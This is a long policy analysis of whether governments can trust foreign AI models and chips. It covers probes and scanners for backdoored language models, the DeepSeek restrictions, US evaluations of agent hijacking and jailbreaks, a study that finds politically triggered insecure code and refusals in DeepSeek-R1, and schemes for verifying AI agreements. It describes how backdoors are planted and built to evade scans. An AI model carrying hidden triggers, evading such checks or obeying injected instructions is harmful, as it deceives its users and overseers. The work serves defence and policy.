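score = h₁u₁ + h₂u₂ + h₃u₃ + …

A probe computes a score from a model's internal activations, and a high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on the *Sleeper Agents* models in 2024. They built the probes from pairs of contrasting statements that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. Given one request that set off the backdoor and one that didn't, the best probes gave the first a higher score more than 99% of the time.

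A probe would not reveal a backdoor unless one of the inspectors' test requests happened to trigger it, and Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect inspectors to have such a request. Probes therefore suit a government that wants an alarm on an open-weight model while it is in use. Even then, if the probe wrongly flagged one request in a thousand, a ministry that handles a million requests a day would get 1,000 false alarms daily.

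In a 2025 test, probes also detected deliberate deception almost perfectly in a larger model, with 70 billion parameters. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), which cites this test, argues that all these successes depend on a conflict between what the model represents as true and what it outputs. A model that had learned to treat the harmful answer as the right one might show no such conflict. A foreign state that wanted a model to spread its view of history could well produce that kind of model, even without trying to evade probes.

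Other researchers have tried to find out how a backdoor works inside the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when the input contained a trigger. Internal signals separated triggered from normal text almost perfectly. The signals that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch, but suppressing certain other signals could stop it. The researchers knew the backdoor from the start. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried the harder task of working out the trigger from the bad behaviour alone. They succeeded on toy examples but failed in more realistic settings.

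### Scanners for open-weight models

Microsoft's scanner, published in February 2026, does not require prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and models with backdoors often memorise the poisoned examples especially well, so the scanner prompts the model in ways that make it repeat such text. It collects strings that keep recurring and tests whether any of them changes how the model processes and answers ordinary questions. The scanner often does not need to find the exact trigger, because part of it can be enough to set off the behaviour.

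Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed response, and five of six that made a model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. Within the range of sizes tested, larger models were not consistently harder to scan.

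The researchers planted most of the backdoors themselves, following the design in *Sleeper Agents*, and did not try to make them hard to find. Microsoft warns that the scanner may miss other types and recommends using it as one defence among several. The scanner needs the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on a hosted model.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) later tested the idea behind the scanner's first step on another type of backdoor, one triggered by a topic instead of a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor. The paper's own method, which compares the suspect model with a second model, made that output stand out, so combining the two approaches may help.

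The value of a clean scan therefore depends on which backdoors a state would plant. The table applies the earlier formula to the scanner's 88% success rate on backdoors that produce fixed responses, on the assumption that the scanner misses every backdoor of a type it was not built for and raises no false alarms.

| Share of likely backdoors that the scanner is built for | d | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
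|---|---|---|---|
| All | 88% | 1.3% | 11% |
| Half | 44% | 5.9% | 36% |
| One in ten | 9% | 9.2% | 48% |

A capable intelligence service would probably avoid the types of hidden behaviour that published scanners find, so the bottom row seems more realistic for a hostile state than the top one. The top row may be about right for a careless criminal who uploads a poisoned model to a public website.

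Analysing a model's parameters without running it can sometimes reveal a backdoor's trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary cases, on two models with fewer than 400 million parameters, but in 0 of 16 cases where the person planting the backdoor had prepared for the scan. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* found that such analysis works best on small models with known examples for comparison, and much less well on large, complex ones. Searching for the trigger was arguably the TrojAI programme's most successful approach, but the report describes traditional detection methods as computationally infeasible for today's large language models.

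The most demanding public test on large models was a contest in February 2026, in which the trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find backdoors in three altered versions of DeepSeek-V3. Contestants had the full weights and could also request the models' internal activity over the internet, according to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by the contestant zxsimon. About 15 people solved a small practice model. Three fully worked out one of the large models, and nobody fully worked out the other two, according to the firm's update as relayed in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by tushard.

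The contest is only a rough guide to how well a government could detect a backdoor. Most entrants probably had far less computing power than a government, and they had to identify both the trigger and the behaviour, while a buyer might reject a model on much weaker evidence. But entrants knew that each model had a backdoor, whereas a ministry examining a model of that size wouldn't know whether it had one.

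### Models compared with chips

Inspectors can copy a model, test thousands of copies at once and throw them away, which is a large advantage over inspecting chips, since they usually have to destroy a chip to see its circuits. They also needn't worry that the copy they tested differs from the others, because matching checksums show that every office will run the same file. They can't check this for a hosted model, and the provider could give one customer a different version from everyone else, much as the NSA altered only the routers bound for its targets.

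Inspectors of an AI model have nothing like a chip designer's layout to compare it with. Nobody can specify in advance what a clean model's parameters should be, and two clean training runs that start from different random numbers will produce different parameters. If a developer has adapted an existing model, inspectors can compare the new version with the original, but most of the differences will be legitimate, and the original may have a backdoor too.

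The closest counterpart to binary equivalence for an AI model would be proof that it came from a particular set of data and training code. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss such proofs, but to rule out the backdoor they describe, inspectors would have to supply the random numbers used in training or verify how the trainer chose them. For a leading model, the supplier would also have to reveal its data and methods, and either repeat an extremely expensive training run or prove each step of the original. Inspectors would then know they had the right training data, but they would still have to search it for poisoned examples. If there were 250 poisoned documents, they could make up only a few in every billion.

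Finding hidden behaviour in a chip or model would not show who was responsible for it. The foundry is an obvious suspect if a chip doesn't match its layout, but an outsider can poison a model without the developer's knowledge by putting documents on the open web. Some triggers may not have been planted by anyone. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes "natural" Trojans, which arise when a model learns a false shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these much like planted ones. A government that finds a trigger in a foreign model therefore has a good reason not to use it, but would need other evidence to accuse the supplier.

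## How governments have judged foreign AI models

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Within a week, its chat app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. By early February, several governments had restricted DeepSeek, too soon for anyone to have properly searched a model with 671 billion parameters for hidden behaviour. The restrictions were based on other concerns, some of which applied only to the app.

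### What changes when the model runs at home

DeepSeek hosts the models behind its app and website and, according to its privacy policy, stores users' data on servers in China. But it also publishes its models' weights, so a ministry can download a model and run it on its own computers, which removes some of the risks that governments cite.

| Risk | On DeepSeek's app or website | On the buyer's own computers |
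|---|---|---|
| Data sent abroad | Certain | Gone, if the computers cannot send data out |
| Censored or slanted answers | Present | Remains, apart from filters added by the hosted service |
| Insecure output | Present | Remains, though the buyer can add its own checks |
| Hidden behaviour | Possible, and the provider can change the model | Possible, but the copy stays fixed and inspectors can study it |
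| Loss of access | Possible at any time | Gone for that copy, but newer versions may not follow |

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate in May 2025 that employees were not allowed to use the DeepSeek app because data might go to China and answers might contain propaganda. But Microsoft had offered DeepSeek's R1 model on its own cloud service since January. Running the model on its own servers dealt with the data problem. Smith said Microsoft had also altered the model to remove harmful side effects, a claim that is much harder to verify.

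### The restrictions on DeepSeek

On 28 January 2025, Italy's data-protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and whether it kept the data in China. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Two days later the authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority acted under the EU's privacy law, so it did not have to show that DeepSeek was spying or that anything was wrong with the model.

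A supplier can sometimes satisfy a privacy regulator. South Korea's privacy regulator suspended new downloads of the DeepSeek app in February 2025 and found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to another Chinese company without their consent. Downloads resumed in April after DeepSeek made changes.

A supplier is less likely to overcome a security objection. Taiwan's premier banned DeepSeek from the public sector on 3 February, citing the country's information security. Officials worried about censorship and about data reaching China. The next day Australia told federal agencies to remove all DeepSeek products from their systems, after a threat and risk analysis that it did not publish. The minister responsible, Tony Burke, said the approach did not depend on a product's country of origin.

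In the United States, the Navy warned its members in January 2025 not to use DeepSeek, and Texas became the first state to ban it from government devices. Other agencies and states then issued their own rules. In December 2025, Congress used the annual defence law to order the Pentagon to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent company.

| Government | Legal ground | Evidence or reason cited | Scope |
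|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | EU privacy law | DeepSeek's own answers to the regulator | The hosted service, for everyone in Italy |
| Taiwan | Government cybersecurity rules | Data leaks to China, censorship | Public bodies and critical infrastructure |
| Australia | Security rules for federal agencies | Unpublished threat analysis | All DeepSeek products on federal systems |
| Czech Republic, July 2025 | Cybersecurity law | Data stored in China, Chinese state power over the company | Public administration, with an exception for open-weight models run locally |
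| US Defense Department | Defence law | Who developed the AI | All DeepSeek AI on its systems |

None of these decisions relied on a backdoor found in the model. The best evidence concerned the hosted service. VentureBeat lists an exposed database, which the security company Wiz found in January 2025, and flaws in the iPhone app. These were good reasons to keep official documents out of the app, but they are little help in judging a copy of the model on a disconnected computer.

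The Czech exception follows from that distinction, which the American defence law does not make. The Czech rule makes sense if the main worry is data. A defence ministry also has to worry about hidden behaviour, which a downloaded model may still contain, so it has a better case for excluding the weights too. Governments reasoned in much the same way about Huawei.

### American tests of Chinese models

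The most detailed official tests of Chinese models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own computers. The results therefore describe the models, not the Chinese service.

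Some of the tests concerned agents, models that use software and take actions for a user. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow such instructions. Other tests used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. The researchers also measured how often models repeated misleading claims that favour the Chinese Communist Party.

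| Test | DeepSeek | American models | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agents tried to send out login codes | 37% (R1) | 4% | Weak safeguards |
| Model answered malicious requests after a jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% | Weak safeguards |
| Model repeated misleading party claims, in English | 5% (V3.1) | 2–3% | Possibly intent |
| Model repeated misleading party claims, in Chinese | 12% (V3.1) | 2–3% | Possibly intent |

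The hijacking and jailbreak results are serious for anyone who wants to give the model access to email or passwords. But they are not evidence that DeepSeek wanted to harm its users, because any attacker could exploit the same weaknesses, and a developer that spent little on safety training would get similar results.

The slanted answers are better evidence of intent, though probably not of a plan aimed at foreigners. Chinese law requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and when a developer trains one model for every market, the effects reach foreign users too. Some of the slant could also come from training on Chinese text that censors had already filtered.

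NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. A foreign ministry that tested it only in English would have missed most of the problem. These figures can't be compared with DeepSeek's in the table because CAISI enlarged its set of questions after testing DeepSeek.

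Safeguards have improved in at least one newer Chinese model. For NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, and none succeeded. Attacks tailored to the model by an automated system did succeed, though GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than other open-weight models and fewer than closed American models. It refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software.

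CAISI tested the American models with all the protections their companies add to the hosted service, while GLM-5.2 ran on CAISI's own servers. This comparison is fair for a buyer choosing between an American service and a downloaded Chinese model, but less fair as a measure of how careful the developers are. Anyone who downloads the weights can also remove the model's refusals altogether.

### An evaluator from a rival government

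CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which also restricts chip exports to China. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". He made no exception for allies' models, so Europeans could apply the same warning to American models.

Some of the centre's duties have been openly political since Lutnick set it up in June 2025. Besides looking for backdoors in adversaries' systems, it must resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and ensure that the United States dominates international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre's new name follows a September 2026 order telling federal departments to replace the term "AI" with "superintelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence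 rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

The centre's political role is a reason to check its results, but not to dismiss them. The model weights are public, so a Chinese or neutral laboratory can repeat many of the tests. CAISI has also published findings that help Chinese developers. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026) put the model about eight months behind the American frontier, but found it cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI had committed to the benchmarks in advance, which made it harder to pick unflattering ones.

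Britain's AI Security Institute joined CAISI in testing another Moonshot model in July 2026. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. This is mainly a danger to the people its users might target, and gives a ministry little reason to fear running the model itself. Britain's participation makes the result more credible, but Beijing is unlikely to regard the test as neutral because Britain is a close American ally.

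CAISI did not report finding a backdoor in any of these models. Its published tests mostly measured ability, safeguards and political slant. They would probably have missed a well-hidden trigger, because auditors who can only prompt a model often miss hidden behaviour even when they know roughly what to look for.

### CrowdStrike's test of insecure code

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), from the American security company CrowdStrike, reports the finding closest to a hidden trigger. Researchers gave 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek-R1 and varied only the description of who the code was for. They ran each task five times with each of 121 descriptions, which produced 30,250 answers. Another AI model judged how secure the code was, and agreed with a human expert on about 91% of a sample of 85 answers.

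R1 wrote vulnerable code in 27.2% of cases when the prompt described the code as being for an industrial control system based in Tibet, compared with 19% when the prompt contained no such description. CrowdStrike describes this difference of about eight percentage points as an increase of almost 50%, which is correct in relative terms. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

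Commentators at Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked its worst examples, because it gave the 27.2% rate for one very specific scenario. A rough calculation supports their caution. Each description produced 250 answers, so the 27.2% rate for Tibet means 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 in a baseline of the same size. Chance would produce a gap that large about once in 70 comparisons, so even if wording made no difference, one or two of the 120 other descriptions would show one.

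The Tibet prompt also changed two things, specifying an industrial control system as well as naming Tibet. The Washington Post, reporting on an earlier release of the research in September 2025, said that R1's code for industrial control systems had flaws in 22.8% of cases when the prompt mentioned no group or region. If the two releases are comparable, Tibet accounts for only about half of the increase. The Post also reported a rate of 42.1% when the system was for Islamic State. Many governments besides China's oppose that group, so the model may write worse code for anyone its training presented as bad.

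R1's refusals are harder to explain as chance. It declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while western models almost always complied. Sometimes it worked out a detailed plan and then refused. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights, so a government running R1 on its own computers would see the same behaviour. A smaller model, made by training one of Meta's Llama models on R1's answers, often showed even stronger biases. A buyer could therefore get these biases from a model built on an American one.

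CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to determine why R1 wrote insecure code, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to do so. It suggested that training R1 to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line may have taught it to associate certain names with negative things, and that this spread to its programming. Researchers call such unintended spread emergent misalignment.

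Other laboratories can repeat the study because R1's weights are public. A government considering the model should repeat it with the names and places that appear in its own work, and publish the rates for every description it tries. Until then, the study is decent evidence that political wording can affect R1's code, but only weak evidence of how much. A bank in Tibet would care more about the code it received than about why the wording affected it.

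### Losing access to American models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that Anthropic withdrew the models worldwide because it couldn't check its users' nationality at scale. The order relied on a power to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. Officials normally use that power for dealings with particular parties, according to Just Security, but this order covered foreigners everywhere, including those living in the United States.

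Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI. The Center for American Progress notes that the order said it did not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. Officials said Amazon had found problems with the models that raised national security concerns. One official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of "begging them" to cooperate. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

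Two weeks after the order, Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, Tech Policy Press reported. Both models were fully available again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. They had been public for only a few days when it was issued, so few foreign customers could have depended on them yet. The order damaged confidence more than it disrupted customers, because it showed that Washington could cut off allies' access to a model without warning.

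European politicians who agree on little else responded by calling for AI that Europe controls. They include Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). *US clampdown on Anthropic models sends EU sovereignty surge into overdrive* (Jones, 2026) reports that the European Commission called the episode another example of why the EU needs technological autonomy. The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, urged states in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) to make managing dependence on foreign AI a priority.

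A technology industry source told Axios that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Hosting the service on European servers would not have helped these customers, because the order depended on who the user was, not where the servers were.

A downloaded model would have kept working. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after the American order, and CAISI judged it about as capable as an OpenAI model from the previous December. A government that mainly fears losing access may find being six months behind acceptable. But it would also be accepting the risks of slanted answers and hidden behaviour, and it would still need chips to run the model, most likely American ones.

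Governments may also face pressure not to choose Chinese models. In August 2026 the White House was drafting plans to make countries pick a side in the AI competition with China, according to a Reuters report cited in Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026).

### Foreign models in China

China controls foreign models mainly through its rules for public AI services, which took effect in August 2023. A provider must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering a chatbot to the public, and must explain its training data and algorithms if they ask. A 2024 technical standard requires a company building a service on someone else's model to use one that is already registered. In practice the registered models have been Chinese, so foreign models can be kept out even if no one has found a backdoor in them.

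American companies also keep their models out of China. OpenAI blocked access from China to its service for software developers in July 2024, and Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese interests in September 2025. A Chinese ministry would therefore have struggled to depend on either company, even if Beijing had allowed it.

The 2023 rules do not cover models that an organisation uses only internally, so they do not prevent it from using foreign open-weight models that way. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted one of Meta's Llama models for military use. Meta said this broke its terms, which prohibited military uses, but it could not switch off a copy the researchers had already downloaded.

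## Checking an AI agreement with hardware that neither side trusts

A government that distrusts a foreign chip can often refuse to buy it. It has less choice once it joins an agreement to limit AI, because it needs evidence of what its rivals do with their chips and must let them gather the same evidence about its own. If the United States and China agreed not to train models above a certain size without safety tests, each would want monitoring equipment in the other's data centres.

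Both governments would have to trust that equipment. The inspecting state needs to know that the results are true even though its rival controls the building where the equipment sits. The inspected state needs assurance that the equipment won't copy its models for a foreign intelligence service or shut down its data centre in a crisis. If one state builds the equipment alone, it can satisfy itself, but the other state then has the same problem as any buyer of a foreign chip.

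### What nuclear inspectors tried

Arms control experts were working on this problem in the 1990s. An inspector who wants to confirm that a sealed container holds part of a nuclear warhead can measure its radiation, but the detailed measurements could reveal how the warhead works. An information barrier is a combination of hardware, software and procedures that keeps the measurements inside a box and shows inspectors only a result in an agreed form, such as pass or fail.

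The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) developed such a barrier under the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. They designed it to check whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed amount.

This protects the host's secrets, but an inspector who sees only a green light has to trust the equipment that produces it. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014) reports that Thomas Shea, who had run the project's office at the IAEA, named this as one of the unresolved issues. If one party builds or checks the equipment, the others may stop believing its results. The project ended before inspectors used the system on any stockpile. *Verification Is Possible* attributes this to political change in Washington and Moscow, not technical failure, and adds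 that a later prototype satisfied American and Russian security forces at a demonstration in 2009. Security officials mainly worry about leaks, so the demonstration is better evidence that the barrier kept secrets than that inspectors could trust its results.

Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007, the first between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. They agreed on a design and in 2009 built two prototypes, one in each country, according to the UK government (2012). *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) describes the result, a battery-powered device made from standard electronic parts. The device checks only whether the ratio between two forms of plutonium is above a threshold. In 2012 the partners tested it on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland.

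The partners also wrote the software in two versions to learn which one inspectors could authenticate more easily. One was in a high-level language, which is easier to read but needs a complex program to translate it for the processor. The other was in assembly code, which is harder to read but much closer to what the processor runs. Huawei's inspectors in Banbury faced the same difficulty with translated code, in products many thousands of times more complicated.

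MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, give the clearest account of how to satisfy both sides. They call the host's check for leaks certification, and the inspectors' check for true results authentication. Each side wants to be the last to examine the equipment before it is used. Their answer is to develop the device jointly and make several identical copies:

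1. The host examines all the copies and certifies them.
2. The inspectors pick one copy at random for the inspection.
3. They pick at least one more at random and take it home, where they can take it apart.
4. Both sides seal the remaining copies and keep them as spares.
5. Both sides test the chosen copy together, then use it.

Neither side may put in a "black box", meaning any part that the other does not fully understand.

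Choosing copies at random discourages cheating. Suppose a host secretly altered five of ten copies, and the inspectors randomly picked one to use and another to take home, where they would recognise an altered copy if they opened it. They would have a 28% chance of using an altered copy and taking home a clean one, which is what the host wants, and a 50% chance of taking home an altered one and exposing the host. Altering more or fewer copies would reduce the host's chance of success.

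Several problems remained. Someone has to guard the chosen copy from the moment it is selected, which is hard for inspectors in the host's own building. MacArthur and colleagues knew of no comprehensive study of the tests a host could allow on site, and wrote that how to carry out random selection in practice was not well understood. They also assumed that both states wanted the agreement to succeed. In a 2010 exercise at a British nuclear weapons site, the Norwegians playing the inspectors were refused plans of the building for security reasons and left with an incomplete picture of what happened there. In 2015, Norway and the United Kingdom still described their device as a research tool. In 2022, they were still holding demonstrations with Sweden and the United States of how to authenticate such equipment.

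All this work went into devices for answering one to three yes-or-no questions about a piece of metal. An inspector checking an AI agreement may need to know which model a data centre trained, and what data and code it used. The chips involved also have tens of billions of transistors.

### Six layers of checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the American research institute RAND, sets out the most detailed plan for checking an AI agreement. The inspected state first declares its large data centres and what it uses them for. Inspectors then have to establish that the declared work happened as described and followed the rules, that the known data centres did nothing else, and that there are no hidden ones. The plan covers only work that occupies thousands of AI chips for months.

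Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checks. One layer, on-chip verification, uses features built into the AI chips. Two layers of off-chip verification use separate devices placed around the chips, and the other three layers depend on people.

| Layer | What inspectors observe | What comes out | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Code, data and models inside the chip | Signed records of the work and of test results | The AI chip's designer, manufacturer and firmware supplier |
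| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Samples to compare with the declared work | Suppliers of the taps and of the computers that analyse the samples |
| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature, electromagnetic signals | An estimate of how much computing took place, and of what kind | Suppliers of the sensors and of the computers that analyse the readings |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Confidential reports | No hardware supplier |
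| Interviews | Employees' answers | Inconsistencies, admissions | No hardware supplier |
| National intelligence | Whatever the agencies can collect | Findings that other states can't easily check | The agencies |

The on-chip layer depends on two features that some AI chips already have. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. The chip can then provide attestation, a signed statement about what software it is running. Confidential computing lets two parties use each other's secrets without seeing them. Both parties read and approve a program, then each sends encrypted data that only this program, on this chip, can unlock. The chip runs the program and signs the result. An inspecting state could use this method to run a safety test on a rival's model and learn the score but not the model's weights. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with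 Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

The signature is only as trustworthy as the chip that produces it, and neither Huawei nor NVIDIA is a supplier that both sides trust. If a Chinese data centre ran on Huawei's chips, American inspectors would have to accept evidence from hardware that their government has restricted for years. If it ran on NVIDIA's, the Americans might be satisfied, but Beijing would worry about what else the chips' features could do, as it did with the H20. Chinese inspectors in an American data centre would depend on NVIDIA's chips for evidence against NVIDIA's customers.

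Network taps copy some of the data that chips exchange. Inspectors then re-run parts of the declared work and check whether it would have produced that traffic. A tap on the links between chips would show the most, but AI chip designers keep those links proprietary and often build them into the same package as the chips. Tapping the links between servers is easier but shows less. A link carrying 100 gigabytes a second would still fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the tap could keep only a random sample. Baker and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to prove from such samples that a data centre did only the declared work.

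Analog sensors show even less detail, but inspectors can still use them to estimate how much computing a data centre has done and compare that with the work it declared. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors can match nearly all of them to declared work, little is left for undeclared work. But if their estimate is off by 5%, 360,000 chip-hours are unexplained, equivalent to 500 chips running all month. Sensors therefore suit rules about very large projects, where a small amount of undeclared computing does not matter much. They will suit fewer rules over time if developers keep finding ways to train a given model with less computing.

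The layers that depend on people avoid the hardware problem, and states could start using them soon. They work because large AI projects involve many people. Google's paper on its early Gemini models lists 1,254 contributors, and OpenAI's on GPT-4 lists 287. A state can undermine these layers by choosing a small, loyal team and watching it closely. Baker and colleagues also expect them to weaken as AI takes over more of the engineering.

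Employees could also expose tampering with the hardware. One person with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in the company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's masks. Dorschel and colleagues, by contrast, thought that a single foundry employee could make such a change unnoticed. Both could be right about different stages of production, but the disagreement makes it doubtful that states could rely on whistleblowers at a foundry instead of examining the chips.

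### The case against relying on the chips

Inspectors get the best view of what a chip is doing from the chip's own features, because with every other layer they have to infer it from outside. But Baker and colleagues argue that today's features, and probably those of the next generation, are not secure enough for an agreement between rivals.

Low-budget researchers have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in confidential computing and related features, across its own products and those of its competitor AMD. Such counts partly reflect how hard people look for vulnerabilities, as they did with Huawei, and some products have improved. Breaking secure boot on an iPhone was common in the early 2010s, but by 2024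 the publicly known methods worked only on phones that had gone years without an update. Still, an agreement would have to withstand intelligence services, which have far more money than these researchers.

The way companies design AI chips makes matters worse. Security experts recommend putting the security functions in a small, separate part of the chip, where they are easier to examine. NVIDIA's chips instead run them on a processor that also does other work. Chip companies seldom ask the best outside laboratories to attack their products. Customers pay for speed, and a company that slows down a chip or delays its release to improve security may lose sales.

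Most research on chip security assumes that someone in the supply chain, usually the designer, is honest. In an agreement between rivals, the designer, the manufacturer, the data centre's owner and its users could all be acting on orders from the inspected government. Inspectors would have to show that each chip matches its design and that nobody hid anything in the design. No published imaging test has come close to showing that an AI processor matches its design. The designer also normally holds the keys that approve new firmware, so the parties would have to revoke those keys and agree on who holds the replacements.

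A company can correct some firmware flaws with an update, but not flaws in a chip's circuits or in firmware permanently stored in it at the factory. Dealing with those could mean replacing the chips, and the new ones could have flaws too. Baker and colleagues give the example of replacing four million chips at $30,000 each, for a total of $120 billion. By one estimate, NVIDIA shipped about that many data-centre chips in 2023. Epoch AI's figures imply that China alone has a stock equivalent to about two million H100s, which would cost around $60 billion to replace at the same price.

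This is a strong argument against making an agreement depend on the chips already in data centres, but a weaker one against on-chip verification as a long-term goal. Baker and colleagues suggest developing a small security block with an open design that experts from all sides have examined, and then persuading chip companies to adopt it. Inspectors could then use their microscopes mainly on that block, though they would still have to confirm that it controls the rest of the chip. Similarly, Scher and Thiergart expect basic versions of confidential computing to be available soon but doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

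### Separate devices and jointly guarded clusters

A separate device can be much simpler than an AI chip, and it doesn't need to train models quickly. States can also add it to existing data centres. If a sensor cost $1,000 to make and install, fitting one to each of four million chips would cost $4 billion, a thirtieth of the price of replacing the chips.

Baker and colleagues propose remedies for these devices that closely resemble the nuclear ones. All parties would use the same design, which would be as simple as possible, openly published and examined by everyone. The inspected state would scan the devices, take apart a random sample and watch over their manufacture and assembly. It would also limit what the devices can send, in many cases by keeping them off the internet. This would stop a sensor from passing secrets to a foreign government, and stop that government from ordering thousands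 of devices to interfere at once. The inspecting state would have its own protections, such as suppliers it trusts and enclosures that reveal tampering.

Simplicity helps, but even dedicated security devices don't have a good record. Publishing a design also helps anyone planning to cheat, because they can study it. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details and keeping others secret. That is hard to reconcile with the nuclear rule against black boxes, because the inspected state has to trust a check it can't read.

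Analysing the readings also takes far more capable computers than a sensor contains. Baker and colleagues propose small computing clusters that the two states guard jointly. The inspecting state supplies, secures and runs the computers, so it can trust the results. The inspected state controls the building around them. It blocks radio signals, searches people as they leave and checks every outgoing message. It can then bring in its models, data and code. The inspecting state can re-run random parts of the declared work to see whether the results match.

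Under this arrangement, neither side has to trust the whole facility. The inspected state can accept it even while assuming that the computers are full of backdoors, as long as no information from them can leave the facility.

The limit on outgoing messages protects some secrets better than others. At eight bits each, DeepSeek-V3's parameters take up about 5.4 trillion bits, which would take almost 15 million years to send at 1,000 bits a day. But a 1,000-character note describing a valuable training method needs only about 8,000 bits and could be sent in eight days. The inspected state would therefore have to check the content of messages as well as their length. This is easiest if the only permitted answer is pass or fail, as with the plutonium detector.

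Choosing which chips to put in the cluster is a harder problem. Code written for Huawei's chips runs best on them, but American inspectors would not trust those chips to check Huawei's customers. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspected state could convert its code to run on chips the inspectors trust. Inspectors could also simulate the distrusted chip in software, but one expert estimated that this would multiply the cost by about 10,000, so it would be practical only for tiny samples. The same code can give slightly different results on different chips, and sometimes on the same chip, so inspectors would need to agree in advance on how closely the results must match.

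Scher and Thiergart also want to re-run declared work in what they call a mutually trusted data centre, which all parties are confident will not leak information about the work. They call this "a tall order" and say that most of the methods they studied need years of research. But they are fairly hopeful, because they think physical access can often substitute for new technology. For example, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras.

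They also favour a simple physical restriction, which is to divide a data centre's chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions, because text requires sending little data, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would not need to see any code, and both sides could examine cables and switches much more easily than an AI chip. This seems one of the better ideas for rivals willing to let inspectors in.

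### Designs and tests from 2026

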